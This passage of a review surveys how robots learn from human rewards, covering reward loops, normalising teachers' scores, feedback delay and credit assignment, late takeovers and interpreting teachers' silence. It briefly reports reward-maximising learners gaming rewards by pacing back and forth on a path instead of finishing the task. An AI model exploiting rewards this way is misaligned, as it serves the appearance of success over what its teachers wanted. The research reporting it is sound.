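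In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that ended the round early. When reaching the goal also ended the round, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one, probably because it was worse at finding loops. For present applications, they recommend learning from immediate reward only. They see far-sighted learning in tasks that continue as a goal for research.

### Rewards as messages

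People might avoid creating loops if they thought of rewards as something the learner tries to collect. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, using virtual dogs that had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Each of 39 people watched 24 dogs take one step each and responded to each step on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

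The researchers then added up each person's responses along a loop that led up the path and back through the garden. The totals averaged +1.20 and were positive for 36 of the 39 people. These people did not assume that dogs ignore later rewards, since about nine in ten thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

When 37 other people trained a single dog that improved over a week, the loop's value still averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues had another 41 people train the dog for longer, so that it performed perfectly for seven days. By then the loop's value was no longer clearly different from 0. People had gradually reduced their praise for correct steps but not stopped it, the same kind of change that made the TurtleBot unlearn.

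Ho and colleagues also ran three studies of 180 people each with dogs or children that really learned from the feedback. Some of these learners maximised reward. Others treated it as evidence of what the teacher wanted. They started with a list of behaviours that the teacher might have in mind, and after each response they raised the probability of the behaviours that would make such a response likely:

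P(behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(behaviour) × P(feedback | behaviour)

People taught the whole task to the learners that looked for evidence. The reward-maximising learners generally learned to stay on the path, but often walked back and forth on it instead of entering the house. Their teachers saw this but did not cut the rewards for the steps the learners were exploiting. Learners that were better at maximising reward tended to be worse at the task.

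In the maze experiment, people gave a larger share of punishments to robots with a higher γ, which seems to conflict with these results. That share can rise even if the teacher's habits stay the same, because a robot that goes in circles gives its teacher more to punish. Ho and colleagues compared rewards for the same correct steps, which is a cleaner test of whether people adapt, though none of their participants taught a robot. People also seem to interpret punishment as a message when they see it used on others. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

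Even if a robot treats rewards as messages, people can mean different things by them. Of the 39 people who judged single steps, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as TAMER assumes. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of them had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood the task. A TAMER robot with such a teacher would learn to stay on the path, but the rewards would do little to steer it towards the house.

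## Can a robot put each person's rewards on a common scale?

The robot can simply turn every score into "good" (+1) or "bad" (−1) before learning from it, but it is hard to decide where to set the cutoff. Under the *midpoint rule*, a score above 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 counts as good and any other score as bad. The generous teacher's 9 and 6 both count as good, and the strict teacher's 4 and 1 both count as bad, so the arm can't learn which box is right from either teacher.

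The *sliding-window rule* instead compares each score with the average of the same teacher's recent scores, for example the last 20. If half the drops are right, the average is 7.5 for the generous teacher and 2.5 for the strict one. Each teacher scores right drops above their own average and wrong drops below it, so the arm gets the same labels from both.

This rule mislabels right drops once the arm is good at the job. If a teacher scores right drops anywhere from 8 to 10 and nearly every drop is right, the average is about 9, so roughly half of the right drops fall below it and count as bad. If the teacher instead gives every drop a 9, the average is exactly 9 and all the drops count as bad, because the version that Yu and colleagues tested treats a score equal to the average as bad.

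A TAMER arm would then go back to old mistakes. Suppose it once put the red cube in the blue box, and the single bad label lowered its prediction for that box to −0.5. If the prediction for the red box is now around 0, two bad labels in a row lower it to −0.75, and the arm tries the blue box again. The teacher's 6 for this mistake lowers the average to 8.85, so right drops count as good until the 6 leaves the window, after which they can be labelled bad again. A longer window makes this rarer, but the rule then reacts more slowly when the teacher's standard changes.

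### Two groups of scores

STEADY, the filter that Yu and colleagues developed, assumes that a teacher's scores fall into two groups, one for behaviour the teacher likes and one for behaviour the teacher doesn't. It keeps a record of both groups, so a long run of good behaviour doesn't push the old bad scores out of memory. It works as follows:

1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average. Those above it form the good group and the rest form the bad group.
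2. It tries each later score in both groups and keeps it in whichever one leaves the two groups further apart.
3. It gives the score a weight, called its confidence. The robot learns from this weight, with a plus sign for a good label and a minus sign for a bad one.
4. If the score could plausibly belong to either group, the filter moves the lowest good score to the bad group and the highest bad score to the good group.

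The distance in step 2 is the *Wasserstein distance*. If each group is pictured as a pile of sand spread along the scale, with the same amount of sand in both piles, the distance is how far the average grain travels when we turn one pile into the other as efficiently as possible. When the good scores all lie above the bad ones, it is the difference between the two averages.

Suppose a teacher has given 80 good scores that average 8 and 20 bad scores that average 5, and the next score is a 7. Adding it to the good group would lower that group's average by about 0.01, while adding it to the bad group would raise that average by about 0.10, so the groups stay further apart if the 7 counts as good. The average of all 100 scores is 7.4, so the 7 would have counted as bad if it were compared with the overall average.

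The 7 goes into the good group partly because that group is larger, so one more score hardly moves its average. Ignoring the exchanges in step 4, the dividing line in this example is about 5.6, but it would be 6.5 if each group had 50 scores. This helps a robot that mostly behaves well and hurts one that mostly fails. With 20 good scores and 80 bad ones, the line rises to about 7.4, and the same 7 counts as bad.

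The exchange in step 4 can correct early errors, such as an 8 put in the bad group and a 6 in the good one. "Plausibly" means that the score is within three standard deviations of both averages, and the filter skips the exchange if the new score is the lowest or highest. But exchanging scores between groups that don't overlap makes them overlap, and the published rule doesn't check for this.

### How much each score counts

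The weight depends on two quantities. A is the share of the score's own group that lies between the two groups' averages, and B is the share that lies between the group's own average and the score. The paper gives two formulas:

- If the score is on the far side of its group's average from the other group, weight = 1 + A + B.
- If it is on the side nearer the other group, weight = 1 − A + B.

Take the teacher whose good scores average 8 and bad scores average 5, and suppose the good scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A is then about 0.50. For a score of 9, B is 0.34, so the weight is 1.84 and the robot learns from a reward of +1.84.

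The second formula seems to contain a misprint. Yu and colleagues describe it as the one that decreases the weight, yet as printed it gives a 6 more weight than a 7, although the 6 is closer to the bad scores. Subtracting B instead of adding it would make the weights fall as they should:

| Score in the good group | Weight as printed | Weight with B subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
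| 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The paper doesn't settle which version the researchers used in their test.

### The test on a real arm

For the test, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER model on each person's recorded feedback from their 90-person study. For the 45 people who had given scores instead of binary feedback, they trained four models per person, processing the scores differently for each. Each of the 225 models then controlled the real arm for 10 attempts at pressing the button.

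The arm earned 10 points for pressing the button and 0.4 to 0.5 for each move towards it. It lost the same amount for each move away and 1 point for pressing down in the wrong place. The total for an attempt, called the *return*, could range from −50 to 14.

| Feedback used for training | How much higher the average return was with STEADY |
|---|---|
| Binary feedback | 4.22 |
| Raw scores, minus 5 | 5.12 |
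| Scores labelled by the midpoint rule | 4.99 |
| Scores labelled by the sliding window | 6.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and large for a task in which success is worth 10 points. Judging from the table, the models trained on scores without STEADY did slightly worse on average than those trained on binary feedback. The sliding window performed worst, even though the researchers had chosen its length of 20 after trying lengths from 1 to 200.

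The comparisons with the other three ways of using scores are the most convincing, because they use the same people's scores and differ only in how those scores are processed. The comparison with binary feedback is less convincing because it involves different people. Yu and colleagues didn't test the good and bad labels without the confidence weights, so the gain could come from either the labels or the weights.

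The task was also easy, and the people weren't responding to a robot that learned from them. Half of the recorded attempts had failed, which suits a filter designed for a mix of good and bad behaviour. If a robot's first 20 actions are all good, STEADY labels about half of them bad, just as the sliding window would, and if they are all bad, it labels some of them good. Robots already trained in simulation may well start with a run of good actions. Yu and colleagues expect STEADY to work with other learning algorithms and harder tasks, since it changes only the feedback, but they tested it only with TAMER and the button task.

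### Starting from the average teacher

STEADY starts from nothing with each new teacher. A robot could instead assume at first that a new teacher is like the average of earlier ones, and adjust as the rewards come in. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this with people who rated the answers of language models from 0 to 100. The method assumes that each person's rating is a straight-line function of a shared reward model's prediction:

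rating = slope × prediction + offset

The generous and strict teachers would differ only in their offsets. A few ratings give only a rough estimate of a person's slope and offset, so the method mixes each estimate with the average for everyone:

estimate used = ω × (the person's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance between people, and V is the variance that measures uncertainty in this person's estimate. If both are 4, ω is 0.5, so the method treats someone who seems 4 points more generous than average as 2 points more generous. If more ratings reduce V to 1, ω rises to 0.8 and the correction grows to 3.2 points.

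With 1,394 raters, this reduced the error in predicting new ratings by 8.58%, compared with using one slope and one offset for everybody. Using only each person's own estimates reduced it by 7.02%. The typical error was still about 23 points out of 100, so most of it came from something other than how each person generally uses the scale. A robot also could not easily guess a new teacher's style from their personal characteristics. Of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender had a detectable link with people's offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

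Raj applied the correction to the output of a finished reward model, and the order of the answers stayed the same. A correction at that stage would therefore not change what a TAMER robot does. Designers would have to correct the rewards before the robot learned from them, which would require data from earlier teachers.

### Using only the order

The relationship between two people's scales may also be nonlinear. For one person, the step from 5 to 6 may mean much more than the step from 8 to 9. A robot can avoid this problem by treating scores as ordered classes, such as bad, fair and good, and ignoring the distances between them.

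In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people rate short clips of a robot using classes such as bad, fair and good. Their reward model predicts a reward for each step, and these add up to the clip's predicted return. The method then sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted return and sets the class boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as the person put in it. If a strict teacher calls 60 of 100 clips bad, 30 fair and 10 good, the boundaries come after the 60th and 90th clips. A more lenient teacher gets lower boundaries.

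During training, the model's penalty depends on the probability it gives to the class the person chose. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that this ignores the order of the classes. If the person gave a 3, a model that predicts a 4 should get a smaller penalty than one that predicts a 1. Kharyal and colleagues add that the method pulls all the clips in a class towards the same predicted return, even if some are clearly better than others.

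Their own method, R4, draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return and compares the ranks with the person's ratings. With n classes, numbered from 0 for the worst, the penalty is

loss = (1/n) × sum of (rank − class)²

Suppose a person rates three clips bad (0), fair (1) and good (2), and the model predicts returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5. The clips' predicted ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. Training lowers the loss by reducing the predicted return of the bad clip and raising that of the fair one. Small adjustments to the model usually leave whole-number ranks unchanged, so R4 uses smoothed ranks, which here are about 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

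If the generous and strict teachers scored clips of the cube arm, R4 would receive the same information from both. The generous teacher's 6 and the strict teacher's 1 would both become class 0, and their 9 and 4 would both become class 1.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if a person's ratings contain no errors, the loss is lowest exactly when the model gives every higher-rated clip a higher return than every lower-rated one. They also prove that the model can still learn the right order from people who make mistakes, provided that better clips get higher ratings on average. When they randomly moved some ratings up or down by one class in a simulated balancing task, R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings altered as the older method did with 10%. However, random errors in both directions average out, and a teacher who consistently overrates one sort of bad behaviour would still mislead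 the model.

### R4 with eight people

In the study with real people, seven participants rated clips of a simulated arm that had to reach a target and stay there, and six rated clips of a one-legged robot that had to hop forward. For each person, the researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings, then used those models to train new robots.

| Task | Average return with R4 | Average return with the older method |
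|---|---|---|
| Reaching (closer to 0 is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopping (higher is better) | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Kharyal and colleagues plot how widely people's ratings varied for clips with about the same task reward, but they don't give a number. Some of this variation may not be error, because the instructions for the reaching task asked people to prefer slow, controlled movements, and a person may give these more or less weight than the task reward does.

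The paper likewise calls the gap between human and simulated ratings small without giving a number. In a separate experiment on the reaching task, robots trained by R4 on simulated ratings reached an average return of −19.9, about 8 points better than with people's ratings. This comparison is rough, because that experiment used a different set of clips with equal numbers in each class. Still, 8 points is about half of R4's advantage over the older method, so the loss in performance from using real ratings may not be negligible.

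The classes that some people used only once could also cause trouble, because R4 draws a clip from every class each time. The single clip in such a class appears in every draw, so one mistaken rating can count as much as all the ratings in a large class.

R4 doesn't use the distances between a person's levels, but it still relies on the person using the levels consistently from the first clip to the last. To help with this, the screen in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) showed teachers four clips they had already scored, with the scores, next to each new one. Teachers could also revise the old scores. A simulated robot learned to press a button from about 300 scores, though only a handful of people took part. Reviewing earlier clips would be difficult while a robot is moving, and *Pref-GUIDE* instead compares only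 scores given within the same five seconds.

### What the order leaves out

Using only the order of each person's scores loses some information, even when people's scales are completely different. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved this for the following case. The arm makes one right drop and one wrong drop, and the generous teacher and the strict teacher are each randomly assigned one to score. Neither person has compared the two drops, so a method that uses only each person's order has to guess, and is right half the time.

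Always trusting the higher score is no better here. It is correct when the scores are 9 and 1, but wrong when the generous teacher gives the wrong drop a 6 and the strict teacher gives the right drop a 4. Wang and Shah instead trust the higher score with a probability that grows with the gap between the two scores, for example

P = ½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

This rule picks the right drop 94% of the time for the 9 and the 1, but only 17% of the time for the 6 and the 4. The average is about 56%, a small advantage in this example, and it is proven to be above 50% for any two people who give better things higher scores. The theory is meant for careful raters, such as people who review scientific papers. Wang and Shah note that people who spend little time on each answer may give scores that contradict their own ranking, and live teachers could do the same.

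None of these methods helps much when people rank the same behaviour differently. In the card-game study by Georgiou and colleagues, people who counted solution cards ranked the robot's wrong choices differently from people who counted features. Nearly everyone gave correct choices a 10, so a filter that only separated correct choices from wrong ones would remove most of the disagreement. But only one of the 220 possible choices on each board was correct, so a robot that began by guessing would rarely receive praise, and it would lose the partial credit that could have guided it towards the solution.

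## Which action does a late reward refer to?

Putting rewards on the right scale doesn't help if the robot credits them to the wrong actions. People need time to see what a robot has done, judge it and press a button. MacGlashan and colleagues put this delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their TurtleBot took a new action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken 6 to 24 more actions by the time a reward arrived.

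Working out which action the teacher meant a reward for is called *credit assignment*. Designers usually either spread each reward over a window of recent actions or shift all rewards back by a fixed time.

### Windows and fixed shifts

A robot that uses a window needs an assumption about how likely each delay is. An action's share of the credit is the probability that the delay leads back to the moment when the robot was taking that action. If all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely, this share is the length of the action divided by the length of the window:

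credit = 0.033 / 0.6 ≈ 0.055

The reward is therefore spread over about 18 actions, with 5.5% for each. In the version of TAMER that MacGlashan and colleagues ran on the TurtleBot, a reward of +1 adds about 0.055 to each action's target, and five quick presses add about 0.27. One reward gives little information about which action was good. Many rewards give more, because the intended action is in the window every time while the actions around it vary.

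This fails with a teacher who takes 1.2 seconds to react. The intended action is then 0.4 seconds too old for the window, so all the credit goes to actions the robot took 12 to 30 steps later. The mistake is often harmless, because a robot that has been driving towards a ball for three seconds is probably still doing so. It matters when the behaviour has just changed. If the robot drives too close to the ball and correctly backs away a third of a second later, the teacher's −1 for driving too close teaches it not to back away.

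A fixed shift gives the reward to the action taken a set time earlier. For COACH on the same TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues chose six steps, or 0.198 seconds. The actions are so short that an error of a tenth of a second gives the reward to an action three steps away from the right one. Six steps is also at the bottom of the range they give for human delays, although COACH reduces the effect of the error by giving part of each reward to older actions.

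*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another remedy, which is to pause the robot at every step until the teacher has had time to respond. A two-minute lesson on the TurtleBot would need about 3,600 pauses.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested what happens when a learner ignores delays in feedback. A simulated teacher approved each step that brought the learner closer to the goal of a small maze and criticised the others. Its feedback was on time in 30% of cases, one step late in 60% and two steps late in 10%. A learner that added the feedback to its task reward, as if it were always on time, did no better than one that received no feedback. Without the delay, the same feedback had helped. The paper's own method learned well even though it wrongly assumed that all three delays were equally likely.

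The assumed delay was only slightly wrong, however. The method assumed 1 step, the average was 0.8, and no feedback fell outside the window. The experiment shows that the shape of the window needn't be exact, but it didn't test whether a robot can cope with a teacher who is slower than the window allows.

### How long is the delay?

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, combined TAMER with a deep neural network so that it could learn from video images. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, had teachers rate a game-playing program continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. Their assumptions about delay differ greatly from those for the TurtleBot:

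| Method | Task | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | TurtleBot | 0.2 to 0.8 s |
| COACH | TurtleBot | 0.198 s |
| Deep TAMER | Bowling game | 0.2 to 4 s |
| GUIDE | Bowling game | 2 s |
| GUIDE | Two maze games | 1 s |

Deep TAMER's long window suited how people taught bowling. They tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw. In Warnell and colleagues' comparison, the nine people who taught with the long window got better results than the eight who taught with a narrower distribution, in which the average delay was 0.56 seconds. The narrower distribution gives less than 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, while the long window gives them about half. The groups were small, but the explanation is convincing. It means that most of the delay came from the game and not from people's reflexes.

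A long window also credits many actions the teacher wasn't responding to. The bowling program made about 20 choices a second, so each reward was spread over about 76 of them. Since teachers gave feedback about once every 25 choices, a typical choice received credit from three rewards. On the TurtleBot, a window of 0.2 to 4 seconds would include the action intended by the teacher who reacts after 1.2 seconds, but that action would be one of about 115 and receive less than 1% of the credit.

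The GUIDE researchers chose their shifts by trying out the games themselves, then applied them to all 50 participants. They acknowledge that delay varies between people and that they have not addressed differences in how people give feedback. Before the lessons, participants took a reflex test in which they clicked as soon as a yellow screen turned green. In one of the maze games, a fast-moving hide-and-seek, people with quicker reflexes trained better players. The researchers think this is because quick ratings match the right actions more closely. But the shift was fixed at one second, so that explanation works only if most participants took longer than a second to respond. Ratings from anyone faster would have been credited to actions earlier than the ones they meant to rate. People with quicker reflexes may also have trained better players because they were more attentive.

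No method in the table measures the individual teacher's delay. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the choice of delay distribution as "largely unexplored", and little or no work seems to estimate a separate delay for each teacher.

Teachers can't reliably report their own delay, since some wrongly believed they reacted within a hundredth of a second. A reflex test would miss the seconds that the bowling teachers spent waiting for the pins. A robot would therefore probably have to estimate the delay during the task, for example by finding the time shift that makes a teacher's rewards easiest to predict from the robot's actions. Even a correct estimate wouldn't help with an anticipatory reward, which refers to something the robot hasn't done yet.

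The problem is larger when a robot has to learn from people's spontaneous reactions instead of button presses. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of how people react to robot errors outside the laboratory, the average reaction time was 18.81 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.56. People also reacted again to the consequences of an error. When a robot dropped a coffee capsule and went on to brew plain water, they reacted to each further step. Speech could help with credit assignment, since in about two-thirds of the sentences people spoke about errors, they said more than that something had gone wrong.

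### Taking over too late

A teacher who can do the task may take over the controls, and the robot can then learn by copying the teacher. A late takeover harms this learning too. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a vehicle that veers off its path. If the teacher takes over just before the vehicle hits a tree, the vehicle learns how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the path.

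One experiment measured how much delay harms learning by having a programmed expert supervise a simulated humanoid robot and collecting three sets of training data of equal size. The robot earned an average reward of 4,165 after learning from takeovers with little delay, 3,714 with average delays, and 3,343 with long delays. Its runs also ended in failure about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

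An obvious repair is to mark the moments just before each takeover as bad and all others as good. With long delays, however, the mistake may lie much further back, and many of the moments in between may have been fine. Zhu and colleagues instead assume that an expert takes over once the errors in a recent stretch of driving add up to more than the expert will tolerate. A late takeover then means that the expert tolerated more. Their method, LfDI, works like this:

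1. After a takeover, the expert says how far things had gone: a minor mistake (1), a significant one such as heading for a crash within 10 steps (2), a critical state (3), or too late to save the run (4).
2. LfDI compares stretches of driving. One that led to a takeover must contain more error than one that didn't, provided that the expert's tolerance was at least as high in the first.
3. It learns a cost for each action, so that the total costs of the stretches fit these comparisons.
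4. The robot learns to copy the expert's actions and to prefer low-cost actions everywhere, including where the expert never took over.

For example, a stretch that led to a takeover at level 3 must be worse than an uninterrupted stretch with a tolerance of 2. A takeover at level 1 can't be compared with an uninterrupted stretch at level 3, because the expert may have let several larger mistakes pass there. The third step uses the formula

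P(A is worse than B) = exp(cost of A) / (exp(cost of A) + exp(cost of B))

and adjusts the costs to make the known comparisons probable. These comparisons alone leave the costs too loosely determined. LfDI therefore also adds random errors to the expert's actions and trains the cost function to predict the size of each error. Without this addition, 99% of the runs in one driving task ended in failure.

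Human experts supervised the learner in three simulated driving tasks. A run failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Measure | LfDI | Copying the expert only |
|---|---|---|
| Highway: average distance | 928 | 510 |
| Highway: failed runs | 34% | 85% |
| Roundabout: completed | 72% | 61% |
| Roundabout: failed runs | 24% | 36% |
| Intersection: completed | 51% | 52% |
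| Intersection: failed runs | 40% | 45% |

The method of rewarding states that don't lead to a takeover failed in every highway run. LfDI's large advantage on the highway may be partly due to the amount of data, since the experts took over more than 2,200 times there, more than twice as often as in either of the other tasks. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the experts had a target tolerance that rose as the driving improved. Zhu and colleagues report that delays also occurred without this guidance, when an expert reacted too slowly or waited to see whether the car would recover.

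The experts' own ratings were useful, as the average highway distance fell from 928 to 706 when the researchers replaced them with the target tolerance. People can apparently say afterwards how serious a situation had become, even if they may be poor at estimating their reaction time in seconds. The researchers didn't compare experts, so it is unclear whether a rating of 2 means the same thing to different people.

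### What the moment of a correction reveals

Some people wait on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. A robot that treated this delay as noise and subtracted it would look for a single bad action 10 to 20 seconds earlier, but the participant was responding to a lack of progress.

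In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that people often take over for this reason. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, in 24 training runs. The researchers used a separately trained policy to judge how good the robot's actions were. When a person took over, the robot's action was about as good, relative to the best available action, as at other times. Takeovers differed from other moments in that the robot's prospects of success had stopped improving, or had worsened, over the preceding steps.

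The researchers then built a simulated teacher that is more likely to take over when progress over the last k steps falls below a threshold. Tests with this simulated teacher ranked six learning algorithms by final success in the same order as tests with real people. However, the comparison covered only six algorithms, and the researchers had tuned k and the threshold on human data. Still, if button presses also depend on progress over several steps, spreading a reward over a stretch of behaviour may sometimes be closer to what the teacher means than assigning it to a single action.

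The moment of a correction can also help a robot work out what the person wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections by 120 people who watched an arm put blocks into holes and could push it at any time. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would step in, given the arm's path and a possible goal, and then turned the prediction around:

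P(goal | time of correction, path) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, path)

If someone grabs the arm halfway through a smooth movement towards the red hole, red is probably not the goal, because a person who wanted red would have no reason to step in.

Combining the timing of a correction with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it gave better estimates of the goal than either source alone, as long as the correction came in the first 90% of the path. When Wang and colleagues included later corrections, timing made the estimates worse. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal. It therefore helps only by allowing an earlier guess, and only for the minority of corrections made before the last tenth of the path.

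Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 of the earlier corrections to learn how people value the arm's behaviour. They assumed that each moment before a correction was a little worse than the one before it, and that the corrected movement was better than the one it replaced. Values learned from the moments before a correction predicted how soon it would come with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for values learned point by point from the corrected movement. The corrected movement was better for identifying the goal. A model that used both did well on each test, and did not do significantly worse with people whose corrections were not in its training data.

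That last result suggests that people have enough in common for a robot to learn something from a new person's timing without first studying that person. But the result is an average over many people, and the researchers have not yet used the learned values to train a robot.

The same delay can also have opposite explanations. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to wait longer as a robot improves because they trust it to recover. In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to step in sooner when the robot seemed more competent, sometimes when no correction was needed. A robot would therefore misinterpret some of its teachers if it assumed that a late correction always shows trust or that an early one always signals a serious mistake.

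## What does it mean when the teacher says nothing?

Timing can help a robot only when the teacher responds, and often the teacher doesn't. The quiet teacher of the cube arm praises right drops and gives nothing for wrong ones, so silence after a drop means it was wrong. TAMER learns nothing from such moments. Other learners count silence as a reward of 0, but Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that a 0 is ambiguous. The robot could take it as a sign to carry on, because 0 is better than −1, or to try something else, because 0 is worse than +1.

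### Four habits

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people teach an on-screen dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The teacher could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and decided when to end the session. About 100 volunteers, including students and members of dog-training communities, completed 227 sessions. In a separate study on Mechanical Turk, some workers taught a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

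The researchers sorted the sessions by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones:

| Strategy | Right action | Wrong action | Volunteers' sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | reward | punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | reward | silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | silence | punishment | 6 | 4 |
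| Inactive | silence | silence | 3 | 10 |

More than half of the volunteers' sessions were reward-focused, compared with about one in nine on Mechanical Turk. Dog trainers often reward good behaviour and avoid punishment. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to teach this way. The Mechanical Turk figures may understate how often people stay silent, because the researchers left out sessions where the learner got less than half the task right. The learner's appearance made no significant difference.

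The task probably matters too. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues had 30 Mechanical Turk workers teach a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a blue chair to the purple room. Teaching was inactive in about four in five cases, and punishment-focused teaching was the next most common. This dog planned its own route and often did the right thing without any feedback, so people mostly left it alone.

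### How much a silence counts

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. SABL treats feedback as evidence about which action is right. It assumes that the teacher first judges whether the action is right, with error rate ε, and then either responds or stays silent. The probability of silence is μ⁺ after an action the teacher considers right and μ⁻ after one the teacher considers wrong.

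For a reward-focused teacher with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, this gives:

| Response | Probability if the action was right | Probability if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) = 0.855 | ε(1 − μ⁺) = 0.045 |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) = 0.005 | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) = 0.095 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ = 0.14 | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ = 0.86 |

With a reward-focused teacher, silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so it counts six to one against the action. A punishment-focused teacher's silence rates are the reverse, so silence counts six to one in favour. If the two rates are equal, silence is no evidence either way. A reward counts 19 to 1 in favour and a punishment 19 to 1 against, whatever the teacher's strategy, because the silence rates cancel out.

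Suppose the cube arm is holding the red cube and gives each of its four options a 25% chance of being the right one. It chooses the blue box, and the teacher says nothing. SABL multiplies the probability for the blue box by 0.14 and each of the others by 0.86, then rescales them so they add up to 100%. The blue box falls to about 5% and the others rise to about 32% each. With the punishment-focused teacher, the same silence would raise the blue box to 67%. The arm then takes the action with the highest probability.

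This also lets the robot recover from a teacher's mistakes. If the quiet teacher praises the blue box by accident, a TAMER arm will keep choosing it, because this teacher never punishes and TAMER ignores silence. Counting silence as 0 doesn't help, since the average reward for the blue box shrinks towards 0 but never falls below that of an untried box. SABL with the settings above abandons the blue box after two silences, because the odds favouring it over any other option fall from 19:1 to 3:1, and then to 1:2.

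SABL uses only the last signal a teacher gives for each action, so someone who presses the wrong button can correct it straight away. It also ignores the size of rewards. This prevents a small reward from making an action less likely, which happened with the TurtleBot, but it also prevents the robot from learning that one right action is better than another.

### Learning the teacher's habit

SABL needs the silence rates in advance, and a robot rarely has them for a new teacher. To work them out, it needs to know which actions were right, which is what it is trying to learn. Rewards and punishments can help it judge this, because they mean the same thing under every strategy. If a teacher has rewarded the dog several times for running left towards a particular rat, left is probably right, and the dog can then estimate the silence rates from how often the teacher was silent when it ran left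 and when it ran elsewhere.

Inferring-SABL, or I-SABL, does this with *expectation maximisation*, a standard method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other:

1. It starts with a random guess at the right action for every situation.
2. It treats this guess as correct and considers every pair of silence rates between 0 and 1. The better a pair explains all the feedback and silences so far, the more weight it gets.
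3. It uses these weights to calculate β, the average strength of the evidence from one silence. For each pair of rates, this strength is the logarithm of the probability of silence after a right action divided by its probability after a wrong one.
4. In each situation, it picks the action with the highest score, where score = α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences, and α = ln((1 − ε)/ε).
5. It goes back to step 2 with the new choices, and stops when they no longer change.

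With an error rate of 0.05, α is about 2.9. The value of β starts at 0, because every reward-focused pair of rates is balanced by a punishment-focused one, so I-SABL ignores silence at first. If it then becomes clear from the record that the teacher is silent after 10% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones, β approaches −1.8, and two silences outweigh one reward.

### Tests with people

In the first volunteer study, 71 people completed at least one session. Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two learners that treated rewards as +1 and punishments as −1. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as 0. SABL learned the right response to all 12 rat positions in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for the other two.

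This advantage can't have come from interpreting silence, because the researchers had set SABL's two silence rates to be equal, which made it ignore silence too. The result favours treating feedback as evidence, but the learners also differed in how they handled repeated button presses. The numerical learners added up all the presses for an action, while SABL used only the last one, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

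The second study is a better test of interpreting silence. It compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL, and 26 people completed at least one session. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, a significant difference. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three-quarters of the task right, and I-SABL did better only after that, as one would expect if it first needs enough feedback to infer the teacher's habit.

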